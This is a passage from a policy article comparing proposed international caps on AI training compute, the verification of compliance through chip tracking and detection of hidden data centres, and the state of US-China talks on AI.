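Two of the proposals also limit the speed of a computing cluster, which can matter more than the cap. Miotti and colleagues would allow at most 10¹⁹ FLOP a second. A cluster running continuously at that speed would take more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Aguirre's limit is ten times higher, so his largest permitted cluster could reach that total in 116 days.

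A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would interfere with very little that companies do today. According to McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than a tenth of that to train, and even the largest models are only around the cap if Sacks's figure is right. The cap would stop the largest runs from growing, but developers could continue to improve their algorithms under it. With a cap of 10²⁵, developers could still train a model like Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5. A cap of 10²⁴ would forbid training such a model, although anyone can already download Kimi K2.5 itself.

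A lower cap mainly gives governments more time before developers can legally reach a given capability. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a capability threefold each year, one that now takes 10²⁷ FLOP will take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. If they cut it sixfold each year, the same drop will take just under four years. The lowest cap therefore gives governments about four to six years more than the highest.

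The lower cap is also far more burdensome. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour, so thousands of companies and universities could afford one. Governments would have to monitor them all and forbid much useful work, which is hard to reconcile with IFP's criterion that a policy should impose little burden if the danger proves small. Scher and colleagues would go further and limit post-training to 10²³ FLOP, so that developers couldn't get around the cap by improving an existing model.

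### What verification must establish

A country that obeys a cap loses its lead to one that cheats, so each side needs good evidence that the other is complying. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three parts. Inspectors must know that the data centres they monitor obey the rules, that every new AI chip goes to a monitored site, and that nobody has kept enough existing chips elsewhere to break the agreement.

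The first part looks feasible. Inspectors could combine cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of work the operator has declared. If doubts remained, inspectors could switch off the chips and check that the chips stayed off. Tracking new chips also looks feasible because so few companies make them. ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced processors, and three companies make high-bandwidth memory.

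Finding hidden chips is much harder, and gets harder as the cap falls. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can spot. In one test, software searching satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

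Those sizes matter because a small hidden site can make up for its size by running longer. In 90 days, 10,000 H100s can do about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is thirty times the lowest cap of 10²⁴ and three times the next. About 80 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. This explains why Scher and colleagues would monitor clusters of only 16 H100s, which would need almost five years to reach it. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs a site, or a group of sites, that is far easier to find.

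Even the highest cap isn't perfectly safe. Public sources link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to specific companies. After attributing many of the rest, Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million remain unaccounted for. If a government gathered a million H100s in one place, it could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month. Hiding a site even a tenth of that size would be very difficult, but Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule it out.

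Export controls complicate this part of the task because they give Chinese companies a reason to hide how many chips they have. A company that smuggled chips in 2025 may not want to declare them to an inspector in 2028. The tracking in the Chip Security Act might help with new chips, and an agreement could offer an amnesty for old ones.

The figure of 10,000 H100s comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But Koopmanschap and Barten leave out political obstacles, how the US and China would check each other's enforcement, and what would happen after someone broke the rules. In Becker's terms, inspections raise the probability of catching a violator, but the governments still have to agree on a penalty large enough to outweigh the advantage of a forbidden training run.

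### Talks between the US and China

Actual talks are far from any of this. In September 2026 the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation, which Amodei welcomes in a footnote. Axios reported that month that the two governments had also agreed to a dialogue on "super intelligence", with another exchange due by November. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit training. Lifland, writing on 1 December, still wanted the US to try for a deal to slow development. He favours a pause in American research, partly to convince China that the US is serious.

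Some of the preparation can begin without a treaty. In an open letter from the summer, quoted by Lifland and colleagues, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. Fist and colleagues also want faster work on verification between parties that don't trust each other. In the meantime, they would extend the American lead to gain time and give the US more leverage in negotiations.

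Beijing could probably enforce an agreement on its own developers. It has ordered Moonshot to get official approval before taking foreign venture capital, Business Standard reports. It is much less certain that Beijing or Washington would be willing to make an agreement. President Trump has cited the risk that China will catch up to argue for lighter rules at home, according to the Greek technology site Infocom. An administration that resists binding limits on American companies has little to offer China in exchange for limits on Chinese ones.
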